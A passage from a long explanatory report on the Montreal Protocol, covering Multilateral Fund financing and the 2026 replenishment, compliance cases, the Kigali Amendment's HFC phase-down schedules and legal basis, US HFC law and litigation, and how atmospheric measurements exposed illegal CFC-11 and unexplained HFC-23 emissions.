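- Its materials cost $60,000 more in the first year, which the Fund agrees to cover.
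- A simpler production process saves $20,000 in that year.

The incremental cost is $500,000 + $60,000 − $20,000 = $540,000. If a company in a developed country owns a quarter of the factory, the Fund deducts that share and pays $405,000. If the owner also doubles the factory's capacity, the owner pays for the expansion.

Costs must be "agreed" as well as "incremental", and the committee decides which items count and how much it will pay per kilogram of chemical removed. This limits donors' obligations, but it also means the committee may not cover a cost that a developing country regards as unavoidable.

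### The 2026 replenishment

The parties refill the Fund every three years. They set the terms of the cost study for 2027–2029 in November 2025, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) published its first estimate in May 2026 as *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). In July delegates requested further scenarios, and TEAP revised its figures in time for the November negotiation.

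The May estimate had three parts, in millions of dollars:

| Purpose | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Ending HCFC use | 451 | 573 |
| Reducing HFC use | 702 | 1,053 |
| National ozone offices and the Fund's standing costs | 129 | 129 |
| Total | 1,282 | 1,755 |

The revised estimate ranged from $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). On Saturday 7 November, the parties agreed on $695 million, of which $360 million was new money and $335 million was left over from earlier years, the Ozone Secretariat reported. The total was 57% of the low estimate and 41% of the high one. The new money was less than 30% of the low estimate.

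Donors had argued since July that TEAP's figures were too high. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted estimates based on what countries actually consume, not on the baselines that TEAP's task force had used. For example, if a country has a baseline of 1,000 units, uses 700 and must get down to 900, it has 100 units to cut when measured from the baseline but none when measured from actual use.

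The donors' method doesn't account for growth. If the same country's use rises by 10% a year, it will reach about 932 units after three years and exceed the limit. Paying for new equipment only then would be too late. The best estimate for such a country probably lies between the two methods' results and depends on how fast its demand for cooling grows.

Donors also pointed to the previous round in 2023, when the parties had agreed on nearly $1 billion for 2024–2026, the largest replenishment in the Fund's history. Australia and the United States said in July that this amount had far exceeded what developing countries needed, and New Zealand complained about the large sum left over. TEAP had also assumed that the 19 developing countries yet to ratify the Kigali Amendment would all soon do so and become eligible for money. When Japan questioned this, the task force conceded that the assumption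 was optimistic.

Many developing countries thought the estimate was too low. They must phase out HCFCs by 2030, while most of them also prepare for their first HFC cut in 2029. Cuba and several island states stressed that some costs are no lower for small countries. A small island needs import licences, trained customs officers and qualified technicians whether it buys 5 tonnes of refrigerant a year or 500. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the task force itself thought that funding for such countries would mostly go on fixed costs and training, leaving too little for other work.

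The Environmental Investigation Agency added that TEAP had left out the cost of managing projects, which could add between 5% and 10%, and the cost of collecting and disposing of old refrigerants. TEAP's low estimate also left all second-stage HFC plans until after 2029 and included no money for the group of countries with the latest HFC deadlines, although that group must freeze its HFC use in 2028.

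The Secretariat called the package "adequate", but many delegates said it did not fully reflect real and growing needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

The leftover $335 million is good evidence that a shortage of money did not hold projects back in the last three years, but it is weaker evidence about the next three. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), the Fund has approved first-stage HFC plans for 91 countries at a total of $174.5 million, an average of less than $2 million each. Early plans pay largely for regulations and training, and converting factories costs more. TEAP also expects funding needs of $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion in 2030–2032, and any work the parties postpone now will add to that.

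Developing countries have binding deadlines and a budget that donors renegotiate every three years. A country that falls behind for lack of money can use the notification clause in Article 5, but it would have to show that the lack of money caused the delay.

### When a party misses its limit

Every party must report its production, imports and exports of controlled chemicals to the Secretariat each year. If the figures exceed a limit, the Secretariat asks for an explanation and can refer the case to the Implementation Committee, which has two members from each of five regional groups. A party can also raise a case about another party or report itself.

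The committee looks for a solution that the government can accept, usually a plan of action with a target for each year. It then recommends a decision to the Meeting of the Parties. The Meeting can offer help, issue a caution or, as a last resort, suspend some of the party's treaty rights, including its right to trade in the chemicals or receive money.

Russia was the hardest early case. It had inherited most of the Soviet Union's CFC industry and a collapsing economy. Because it counted as a developed country, it had to stop production by January 1996 and could not draw on the Multilateral Fund. In May 1995 Russia and four other eastern European countries told the parties that they could not meet the deadline, and Russia wanted more time. The Implementation Committee treated the statement as Russia's report of its own future non-compliance.

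That December the parties refused to change the deadline but supported international aid for Russia if it supplied better data and a detailed plan. They also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, mostly to other former Soviet republics. Russia objected to the restrictions, but the parties adopted the decision without a vote.

The money came from the Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, and later from a group of donor governments. Under a 1998 agreement arranged by the World Bank, the donors paid Russia's producers to close. Seven plants stopped making CFCs and halons in December 2000, almost five years late.

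Cutting off all trade in 1996 might have produced a worse result by pushing Russia out of the treaty with its factories still running. But the more patient approach let Russian CFCs supply part of the black market in the West during those years. It is also unclear how much the procedure achieved on its own. The export limits and demands for data gave donors some assurance that their money would end production, but without the money Russia had little reason to close the plants.

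The parties did not use their last resort until 2025, when they suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs with other parties. North Korea has a small economy and few trading partners, so the case is a poor guide to how the parties would treat a major producer.

The parties failed to agree on the committee's membership at their 2025 meeting because two countries wanted an eastern European seat, and they had to hold an extraordinary meeting in July 2026 to resolve the dispute. Seki warned beforehand that the dispute might force the first vote in the Protocol's history, but the parties compromised and approved the members by acclamation. The committee can now resume its work on the figures that governments report, but that work does not cover unreported production, such as the illegal CFC-11 of the 2010s.

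## The Kigali Amendment: from ozone to climate

Until 2016 the Montreal Protocol set no limits on HFCs, although its deadlines for phasing out other chemicals had created most of the market for them. HFCs had no large commercial use before the CFC phase-out of the 1990s, according to *A gift from the Montreal Protocol parties to the Climate Convention* (2015), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet. Manufacturers then began using HFC-134a in car air conditioners and other HFCs in shop freezers, room air conditioners and foam. Car air conditioners came to account for about a quarter of world HFC use. By 2015 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15% a year, a rate that doubles it every five to seven years.

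HCFCs had been an easier problem legally. They deplete ozone, so the parties could limit them under an ozone treaty and allow long deadlines. HFCs barely affect the ozone layer. In 2015 Margaret Hurwitz of NASA and colleagues estimated that HFCs would lower global ozone by 0.035% by 2050, indirectly, by warming the stratosphere. Their effect on the climate is far larger. Governments were promoting HFCs under the Montreal Protocol even though the Kyoto Protocol listed them among the gases that rich countries had promised to limit.

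### From the first proposals to Dubai

In 2008, the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had sued over methyl bromide, was among the first to suggest adding HFCs to the Protocol, according to its staff members Kaur, Doniger and colleagues (2026) in *10 Years After Kigali*. Micronesia and Mauritius, two island states threatened by rising seas, formally proposed the change in 2009. The United States, Mexico and Canada followed with a joint proposal in 2010.

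HFCs then caused less than 1% of the warming from long-lived greenhouse gases, so the case for controlling them rested on projections. In 2009 Guus Velders and colleagues estimated in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that, without controls, HFC emissions would reach 5.5 to 8.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2050, equal to 9 to 19% of projected carbon dioxide emissions that year. Most of the growth would come from developing countries, which were buying air conditioners and would soon have to replace their HCFCs.

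For several years the parties could not agree to form a negotiating group, partly because India and the Gulf states objected. The politics changed in June 2013, when Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed to use the Protocol's institutions to phase down the production and consumption of HFCs, while countries would keep reporting HFC emissions under the climate convention. China was the largest producer, so its support removed one of the main obstacles. India put forward its own proposal in 2015.

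In Dubai that November, the parties agreed to work towards an amendment in 2016 and scheduled extra meetings to prepare it. They agreed to look first for solutions to a list of difficulties, including funding, the needs of very hot countries and the legal relationship with the climate convention.

### The bargain in Kigali

When delegates met in the Rwandan capital in October 2016, they had four proposals to reconcile. TEAP had estimated what each would achieve by 2050 and what it would cost the Multilateral Fund, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016). Emissions are in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent:

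| Proposal | Avoided in developed countries | Avoided in developing countries | Cost to the Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 10.7 | 75.9 | $3.4–5.3 billion |
| Island states | 12.5 | 74.9 | $4.6–7.0 billion |
| European Union | 11.5 | 53.3 | $5.6–8.5 billion |
| India | 10.0 | 26.1 | $9.3–14.2 billion |

India's proposal had the slowest schedule for developing countries and was also the most expensive. It would have cost the Fund about eight times as much per tonne avoided as the North American proposal. A later start gives companies time to build more HFC factories, which the Fund then has to help convert. These estimates covered only factory conversion, and TEAP warned that HFC consumption was hard to forecast. Still, the ranking gave supporters of early action a strong argument.

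The developing countries disagreed among themselves as much as with the donors. In July they had discussed six groups with different dates. In Kigali they narrowed these to two, and Kuwait presented the idea on their behalf. Canada complained that it could not judge the climate benefit without knowing which countries would join which group. African and island states wanted an early freeze, while Indonesia, Thailand and Cambodia preferred a freeze in 2025 to one in 2024 but did not block the deal. India, which had proposed a freeze in 2031, accepted 2028.

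More than 40 ministers attended, which made it harder for negotiators to stall by saying they had to consult their capitals. Lawyers drafted the text while others were still settling its contents. Delegates first read it through in the early hours of Saturday, 15 October, and adopted it just before 7 a.m. During that last session, Russia proposed that contributions to the Fund for HFC work be voluntary. The European Union replied that for many countries the money was a condition of the whole agreement, and Russia dropped the proposal in return for having a statement put on record.

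### Did HFCs belong in an ozone treaty?

Supporters of the amendment based their legal case on the Vienna Convention, the parent treaty of 1985. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Article 2 of the Convention obliges the parties to protect people and the environment against adverse effects of human activities that modify the ozone layer.
2. Article 1 defines adverse effects to include "changes in climate".
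3. Phasing out CFCs and HCFCs is a human activity that modifies the ozone layer, because it lets the layer recover.
4. The phase-out led companies to adopt HFCs, which change the climate.
5. The parties therefore have a duty to limit this harm, and the Protocol gives them the means to do it together.

The first two steps come directly from the treaty, and the fourth is mostly documented fact, although rising demand for cooling also drove HFC growth. The third step is weak because the Convention's drafters were plainly thinking of activities that damage the ozone layer, and it is a strained reading to count the layer's repair as a modification with harmful side effects. A more specific duty in the same article covers only adverse effects that result from a change in the ozone layer. Warming from HFCs doesn't result from such a change, so supporters had to rely on the broader wording in step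 1.

Even if the first four steps hold, the fifth shows only that governments should act, not that they must act through the Protocol. The better reasons for choosing the Protocol were practical. It already had a system for counting chemicals made by the same companies, experts who knew the substitutes, and a fund to pay for them.

Opponents of an HFC amendment pointed out that governments had already assigned HFCs to the climate treaties. The 1992 climate convention covers greenhouse gases "not controlled by the Montreal Protocol", and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol named HFCs among its targets. Many developing countries also had a practical reason to keep HFCs there, because Kyoto imposed binding cuts only on developed countries, whereas an HFC amendment would impose them on everyone. Others worried that if the ozone treaty took on climate change because it worked well, this would set a precedent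 and governments might bring it any environmental problem.

The supporters' argument addresses that last worry because it covers only harm that the ozone controls helped to cause, so it could not justify limits on, say, coal or plastic. Ozone officials liked to frame this as a matter of responsibility. The Ozone Secretariat's *Briefing Note on Ratification of the Kigali Amendment* (2017) describes the treaty as one that "takes responsibility for HFCs".

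Under the opponents' reading of the climate convention, controlling HFCs through the Montreal Protocol would release governments from their climate obligations on those gases, because the convention's commitments apply to gases "not controlled by the Montreal Protocol". Article III of the amendment prevents this by stating that the parties do not intend to exempt HFCs from the relevant commitments under the climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol. HFCs now fall under both the Montreal Protocol and the climate treaties, much as Obama and Xi had agreed.

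The legal question remained partly open. Legal Planet reported that the parties had agreed in Dubai that the Protocol had jurisdiction. Less than a year later in Kigali, Russia, speaking also for Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, stated that HFCs do not harm ozone and fall outside the Protocol's mandate, but it then joined the consensus. The United States proposed a preamble sentence on the climate effects of moving away from ozone-depleting chemicals, but withdrew it after other delegations questioned it. The final text therefore does not explain why an ozone treaty should cover these gases.

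This hardly matters for the states that have ratified, since they have accepted the change. Russia, Belarus and Tajikistan have since ratified. The parties did not settle whether the Vienna Convention required or even anticipated such a step, so a government that wanted to add another gas that does not deplete ozone would have a precedent but no agreed principle. The Secretariat's explanation has also shifted. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) refers to changes in the climate "that affect the ozone layer", the reverse of the link in step 4.

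### From ozone potential to warming potential

The amendment adds Annex F, a list of 18 HFCs. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) gives the warming potential of each, from 53 for HFC-152 to 14,800 for HFC-23. China persuaded the other parties to leave out HFC-161 because its warming effect is very low. The parties also left out hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), a newer family of refrigerants that break down quickly, because they wanted companies to use these as substitutes.

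HFCs have an ODP of zero, so any quantity would have counted as zero under the old formula. The parties therefore used GWP instead of ODP for HFCs. As with CFCs, governments can choose which chemicals in the group to cut. R-410A, a common refrigerant for air conditioners, is an equal mixture by weight of HFC-32 and HFC-125. The treaty's values give it a GWP of (675 + 3,500) ÷ 2, or about 2,088. A country that replaces 1,000 tonnes of R-410A with the same weight of pure HFC-32 reduces its calculated level from 2.09 million to 0.68 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a cut of 68%. Every schedule ends at 15 or 20% of the baseline rather than at zero, so some of that HFC-32 could remain in use indefinitely.

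The values come from a 2007 IPCC report. Later research has revised some of them, but the parties can update both the values and the percentage limits by adjustment.

### Four groups and four schedules

Earlier controls had one schedule for developed countries and one for developing countries. In Kigali the parties divided each side in two. The percentages below are the share of its baseline that a party may consume, and similar limits apply to production:

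| Group | HFC years in baseline | Share of HCFC baseline added | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–13 | 15% | 90% from 2019, 60% from 2024, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034, 15% from 2036 |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 2011–13 | 25% | 95% from 2020, 65% from 2025, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034, 15% from 2036 |
| Article 5 Group 1: most developing countries, including China | 2020–22 | 65% | 100% from 2024, 90% from 2029, 70% from 2035, 50% from 2040, 20% from 2045 |
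| Article 5 Group 2: Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | 2024–26 | 65% | 100% from 2028, 90% from 2032, 80% from 2037, 70% from 2042, 15% from 2047 |

The HCFC share makes room for equipment that had not yet switched to HFCs when the baseline years ended. Take an invented country in Group 1 that used an average of 10 million tonnes of HFCs a year in 2020–22, measured in carbon dioxide equivalent, and had an HCFC baseline of 4 million tonnes in the same unit. Its baseline is

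10 + (0.65 × 4) = 12.6 million tonnes.

It may therefore consume:

| Years | Share of baseline | Limit, million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–28 | 100% | 12.6 |
| 2029–34 | 90% | 11.34 |
| 2035–39 | 70% | 8.82 |
| 2040–44 | 50% | 6.3 |
| 2045 onwards | 20% | 2.52 |

The "freeze" lets this country increase its use by 26%. Even after the first cut in 2029, it may use 13% more than it did in 2020–22. A country that still relied heavily on HCFCs will need some of that extra allowance, because its HCFC deadline falls in 2030. The early limits require very little of a country that had already moved to HFCs.

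Group 2 has a lower final limit but reaches it much more slowly. The yearly limits from 2029 to 2046 add up to 15 times the baseline for a Group 2 country, against 11.8 times for a Group 1 country. The Group 2 country must then cut its use from 70% to 15% of baseline in a single step in 2047. Its last baseline year is 2026, so every extra tonne of HFCs that India or Saudi Arabia buys this December still raises its future limits. The parties had accepted the same incentive in the 2007 HCFC deal.

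### Hot countries and HFC-23

Some HFC substitutes cool less efficiently in extreme heat. The parties therefore created a separate exemption for any country where the average peak monthly temperature exceeds 35°C for at least two months a year, measured over ten consecutive years. Countries outside Group 2, such as Mali, can apply. The exemption covers certain kinds of air conditioner, such as large ducted systems, and only where no suitable alternative exists. It initially lasts four years, after which TEAP reviews the alternatives and the parties consider an extension. A government that uses the exemption gets more time, but the Fund will not pay to replace HFCs while they are exempt.

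HFC-23 needed a different kind of rule because it is mostly an unintended by-product of making HCFC-22. A limit on production and trade would not cover gas vented from factories. Since 2020, each party has had to ensure that every plant making HCFCs or HFCs destroys its HFC-23 "to the extent practicable", using an approved technology, and to report each plant's emissions.

Delegates considered limiting HFC-23 to 0.1% of the weight of the main product. For a plant making 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, that would have allowed 10 tonnes of HFC-23, with the warming effect of 148,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Belarus doubted that anyone could measure so precisely, and the number does not appear in the treaty. The phrase that replaced it lets governments argue about what is practicable. This is a serious weakness because reported emissions are still well below what scientists find in the air.

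### Results after ten years

The amendment took effect on 1 January 2019, more than a year after it reached the 20 ratifications it needed. By 18 November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, allAfrica reports. The 22 that had not ratified include Iran, Iraq and Qatar from Group 2, and Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Uzbekistan.

According to the Ozone Secretariat, all but one of the developed countries that are parties to the amendment have met their first two targets, and almost all of the developing countries in Group 1 met the 2024 freeze. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. In developing countries, they peaked in 2022, two years before those countries' limits began.

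The fall is encouraging, but it started from a peak in 2022, the last year that counted towards Group 1 baselines. Companies therefore had a reason to make and import as much as they could before the year ended. Gas counts as consumed even while it sits in stock, so part of the fall in 2023 and 2024 may reflect companies using up what they had stored. Figures for 2025 and 2026 should show whether underlying use is falling too.

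Estimates of the warming avoided differ mainly because researchers compare the amendment with different versions of a world without it. The 2022 scientific assessment gives 0.3 to 0.5°C by 2100, a range that IISD, the institute that publishes Earth Negotiations Bulletin, repeated in its coverage of the 2025 meeting. The Secretariat's October 2026 briefing puts the benefit at 0.1°C by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. In *Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics* (2022), Velders and colleagues separated the effect of the amendment from that of national laws already in force in 2020:

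| Scenario | Warming from HFCs by 2100 | Avoided if all comply with Kigali |
|---|---|---|
| No controls at all | 0.28–0.44°C | 0.24–0.40°C |
| National policies of 2020 only | 0.14–0.31°C | 0.10–0.27°C |
| Kigali Amendment | About 0.04°C | |

The last column shows how much each scenario differs from the Kigali one. The second row is probably the fairer test of what the amendment adds, although it may understate the effect, since some governments wrote their national rules expecting an international agreement. Even the smallest figure, a tenth of a degree, is a large effect for one family of industrial gases.

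Officials sometimes cite a full degree of avoided warming, as Seki, the executive secretary, did at the November 2026 meeting. That figure includes gains from more efficient cooling equipment, which the amendment does not require. In many air conditioners, the electricity used over the machine's life causes more emissions than leaked refrigerant. The parties have asked TEAP to study efficiency and have set aside money from the Fund for it. But the Secretariat expects world cooling capacity to more than triple between 2022 and 2050, and warns that cooling emissions could almost double by mid-century even if every party meets its HFC limits.

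### The United States

An American court also considered whether HFCs belonged under ozone rules. EPA had banned HFCs in certain products under a section of the Clean Air Act about unsafe substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. In 2017, in *Mexichem Fluor v. EPA*, the D.C. Circuit ruled that a company that had already switched to HFCs was no longer replacing an ozone-depleting chemical, so EPA could not use that section to make it switch again.

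Congress solved the problem with the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which President Trump signed in December 2020. The act requires EPA to cut HFC production and consumption to 15% of a baseline by 2036, using the same percentages as the treaty. Much of the American chemical and cooling industry supported it, having already invested in substitutes. The Senate approved ratification of the Kigali Amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27.

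The order makes the American cuts more durable. They rest on an act of Congress, so a president who left the treaty would still have to enforce them. Trump ordered the United States out of the UN climate convention in January 2026 but has not withdrawn from the Kigali Amendment. In June the Supreme Court refused to hear a challenge to EPA's powers under the AIM Act, which left in place a ruling in the agency's favour (Kurt, 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*).

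EPA has more freedom over the rules that decide which new equipment may contain HFCs. In May 2026 it relaxed these, giving some industries five more years to switch, as Chemnick (2026), in *California sues EPA over delayed climate-friendly coolant rule*, reports. Supermarket refrigeration is one of the main beneficiaries. The delay provoked lawsuits from several directions:

- Trade groups for heating and cooling companies sued in June. One of them called the change "economically reckless", according to Slone (2026), in *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court*.
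- Eighteen states, Washington, D.C. and New York City sued in July, according to SEJ's *States, NYC Sue EPA For Relaxing Climate Rule Over Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026). The Natural Resources Defense Council also sued.
- Alta Refrigeration, a manufacturer in Georgia that the administration had praised, sued because it thought the rollback did not go far enough, as McKenna (2026), in *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*, reports.

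The rollback lets companies keep installing equipment that needs HFCs, but it does not raise the national limit on HFC supply, which will fall from 60% to 30% of the baseline in 2029. That should push up refrigerant prices and could increase pressure on Congress to loosen the limit. For now the limit looks fairly secure, much more so than the equipment rules.

### Proposals for faster cuts

The parties have often set modest limits and tightened them later, and many delegates left Kigali expecting to do the same with HFCs. In a decision adopted with the amendment, the parties told TEAP to review alternatives in 2022 and every five years after that. The next review is due in 2027, when the parties will also consider the new scientific assessment.

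There is evidence that faster cuts are feasible. The Secretariat reports that most of the national plans approved so far show that developing countries can move faster than the treaty requires. It also cites studies of China and India in which quicker changes of refrigerant reduce demand well below the Kigali limits. Kaur and colleagues also argue for a faster transition. At their 2025 meeting, the parties had already asked TEAP to include accelerated HFC cuts in its funding study, according to *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, the Environmental Investigation Agency's account of the meeting.

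An adjustment cuts actual consumption only if the new limit is below what a country would otherwise use. Suppose the parties brought Group 1's 70% limit forward from 2035 to 2030. The invented country's limit would fall from 11.34 to 8.82 million tonnes for five years, removing 12.6 million tonnes of permitted consumption in total, equal to one year's baseline. If the country was going to use only 8 million tonnes a year, the new limit would prevent a later increase but would not cut current use. It would still have some value, because a company deciding whether to build an HFC factory would know that it could not count on the unused allowance.

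Money is the strongest reason to wait. The Fund's new budget is far below what TEAP estimates even the existing schedule requires. Without more funding, developing countries are unlikely to accept earlier cuts, and they have enough votes to block them. TEAP found in 2016 that early action costs less overall, but it still requires funding upfront.

Group 2's baselines will not exist until its members report their 2026 figures, so nobody can yet say how much room its limits leave. In 2016 the parties also agreed to consider postponing Group 2's freeze by two years if its cooling industries grew fast enough. An adjustment for developed countries and Group 1 is therefore more realistic than one for all parties.

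The Ozone Secretariat lists no change to the HFC schedule among the main results of the November 2026 meeting. RNA News' *Global partners push to accelerate Kigali Amendment implementation to limit warming* (2026) reports that ministers, companies and charities met in Kigali two days after that meeting ended and renewed their commitment to faster implementation. This commits them to carrying out the present limits sooner but does not change the limits. If a government proposes an adjustment in time for the 2027 meeting, it could take effect around the middle of 2028, shortly before Group 1's first cut. An adjustment proposed a year later would take effect after that cut had begun.

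### A second theory of harm

The amendment added a second theory of harm to the treaty, in which some of the same companies' products trap heat. The original theory still holds. Chlorine and bromine destroy ozone as scientists had worked out by the late 1980s, and the limits on CFCs, halons and HCFCs still use ODP. The treaty's annexes now list both an ODP and a GWP for HCFC-22. The ODP determines how much HCFC-22 a country may use, and the GWP helps to determine how much HFC the country may use.

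Scientists had known since the 1970s that CFCs warm the climate, and the Protocol's 1987 preamble mentions the climatic effects of the controlled chemicals. Governments needed no new discovery to act, and most already accepted the harm, but they took seven years to decide to use an ozone treaty against it. It took this long even though HFCs came from the same industry, went into the same machines and passed through the same customs offices as the older gases.

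Those similarities seem to have mattered more than the treaty's stated purpose in deciding which gases it controls. Nitrous oxide depletes ozone, but it comes mainly from farming and the parties have never limited it. HFCs barely affect ozone, but the parties added them because they already knew how to count them, replace them and pay for the change.

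## Checking reported figures against the atmosphere

The parties judge compliance using figures from governments. Most governments get these figures from the companies that make and trade the chemicals, so they omit hidden factories and unmeasured vents. Scientists can independently check the world total for long-lived gases, because whatever escapes mixes through the atmosphere, but AI regulators have no equivalent check.

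### Working out emissions from the air

A gas that lasts for decades spreads around each hemisphere within months and crosses the equator in about a year. Away from cities and factories its concentration is nearly uniform, so a few stations on remote coasts and mountains are enough to estimate the total amount in the atmosphere. Most of the measurements come from two networks, NOAA's and the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), which an international group of research institutes runs.

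The simplest calculation treats the atmosphere as a single box:

emissions = change in burden over the year + (burden ÷ lifetime)

The burden is the total mass of the gas in the air. The lifetime is how long an average molecule survives, so burden divided by lifetime gives the amount destroyed each year.

In round numbers close to those for CFC-11 in the early 2010s, the air holds 5.5 million tonnes and the lifetime is 55 years, so 100,000 tonnes break down each year. If the amount in the air falls by only 45,000 tonnes in a year, new emissions must have replaced the other 55,000. Old foam and refrigerators could account for that much. If the amount falls by only 30,000 tonnes a year a few years later, emissions have risen to 70,000 tonnes a year, and the extra 15,000 need an explanation.

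Scientists do not know the lifetime exactly. If it were 50 years, 110,000 tonnes would break down each year and the two emissions estimates would be 65,000 and 80,000 tonnes. The increase would still be 15,000 tonnes, so researchers trust the estimated change in emissions more than the estimated level.

In practice, scientists divide the atmosphere into several boxes, often 12, to allow for the slow mixing between hemispheres and with the stratosphere. Comparing the hemispheres also gives them evidence of rising emissions, because most industry is in the north and an increase in emissions raises the northern concentration further above the southern one.

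### Tracing a gas upwind

Scientists can't tell from a global total which country the emissions came from. To find out, they need stations that are closer to the sources and take readings every few hours. The station at Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, records clean ocean air on some days and air from China, Korea or Japan on others. Concentrations rise sharply when the wind has crossed a source.

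A weather model then traces the air in each reading backwards. It follows thousands of imaginary particles upwind for several weeks and counts how often they passed near the ground in each square of a map. Suppose Monday's air crossed only region A, where every 1,000 tonnes of yearly emissions would raise the reading by half a part per trillion. The station records 2 parts per trillion above the background, so region A emits about 4,000 tonnes a year. Tuesday's air spent half as long over A and then crossed region B. The reading is again 2 parts per trillion above the background, but A accounts for only 1 of them, so the other must come from B. If B has the same effect per tonne as A had on Monday, it emits 2,000 tonnes a year.

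Researchers solve thousands of such equations together, usually starting from a guess about where the emissions are. Errors in the modelled winds cause errors in the emissions estimates. A region that is seldom upwind of any station hardly affects the readings.

### The illegal CFC-11

Reported production of CFC-11 had been close to zero since 2006, and the last deadline for ending it passed in 2010. From then on, emissions should have come from old foam and equipment and slowly declined. The concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, but then the decline slowed by about half.

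In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported in *Nature* that CFC-11 emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year since 2012, or about a quarter. Demolition might have been releasing gas from old buildings faster, or a shift in the circulation of the stratosphere might have slowed the breakdown of CFC-11 and made emissions appear to rise more than they had. The team's more detailed models suggested that the shift could account for up to half of the estimated increase. But the difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres had also grown by 50%, which pointed to new emissions in the north, and old foam would have had to start leaking implausibly fast to explain the rise. The team concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

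The Environmental Investigation Agency followed this up and reported in July 2018 that 18 Chinese foam companies had told its investigators they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. China's environment ministry inspected more than a thousand companies and said it had found the gas at about ten of them. That November the parties asked the science and technology panels to investigate and urged governments to look for illegal production.

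In May 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues reported, also in *Nature*, that yearly emissions from eastern China had been 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. They used readings from Gosan and the Japanese island of Hateruma. The increase came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. They found no comparable increase in any other region the stations covered.

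China closed illegal workshops, started planning its own monitoring network, and tightened supervision of plants that produce carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province jailed the head of a foam company that had bought the illegal gas. The parties did not take China through the non-compliance procedure, which relies on the figures governments report.

Two papers in *Nature* in February 2021 described the result. Montzka's team found that global emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 ± 10,000 tonnes, about equal to the 2008–2012 average. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China were down to 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes in 2019, somewhat below their level before the illegal production.

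The excess therefore lasted about seven years. Scientists took more than five years to detect it and publish their findings, and emissions took about one more to fall. Scientists did not confirm the fall until 2021. Much of the drop had probably happened before anyone published a map of the source, so the global figure and the investigators' visits seem to have been enough to start the crackdown.

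The treaty limits production, but air measurements show only what has escaped. Much of the illegal gas went into insulating foam that will leak for decades, so some of the damage is still to come. Montzka's team estimated that this foam and other stocks had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the world's CFC-11 bank by 2020, which leaves the eventual harm very uncertain. Nobody found where the rest of the excess emissions came from. According to the Scientific Assessment Panel's 2022 assessment, some CFC-12 may have come from the same operations. The panel could not establish whether all the unexpected CFC-11 emissions had stopped, because the uncertainties about banks and the gaps in monitoring were too large.

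### The missing HFC-23

HFC-23 forms when a plant making HCFC-22 adds too much fluorine to its raw material, chloroform. Without controls, the process yields 1 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. The Kigali Amendment requires plants to destroy this by-product as far as practicable, and by the end of 2023 every country that reported making HCFC-22 had been bound by this requirement for more than a year.

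Anyone can roughly check the world total with the figures that Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel Response to Decision XXXVI/3*, presented to the parties. In 2023 the air contained 36.8 parts per trillion of HFC-23, 0.97 more than the year before, and the gas has a lifetime of 228 years. One part per trillion of HFC-23 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 12,400 tonnes, so:

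- The burden was 36.8 × 12,400, or about 456,000 tonnes.
- It grew by 0.97 × 12,400, or about 12,000 tonnes.
- Natural breakdown removed 456,000 ÷ 228, or 2,000 tonnes.

Emissions were therefore around 14,000 tonnes. The panel's fuller model gives 14,200 ± 700 tonnes. This estimate is much less uncertain than the one for CFC-11, because so little HFC-23 breaks down that an error in its estimated lifetime barely changes the result. Satellite readings of the upper air show nearly the same growth rate as the ground stations.

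Governments reported about 1,000 tonnes. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) adds every other source its experts could identify:

| Source of HFC-23 | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| By-product emissions reported by parties for 2024 | 1,003 |
| Turning HCFC-22 into ingredients for fluoropolymers such as Teflon | 100–1,000 |
| Waste and products leaving HCFC-22 plants | 10–1,000 |
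| Electrochemical fluorination, another way of making fluorine compounds | 10–100 |
| Fire protection, very cold refrigeration and electronics | 280–300 |
| Other chemical manufacture, feedstock use and impurities in HCFC-22 | About 120 |
| All known sources | 1,500–3,500 |
| Emissions derived from the atmosphere, 2024 | 14,000 ± 1,000 |

The panel puts the difference at roughly 10,000 tonnes and says that nobody can currently explain it.

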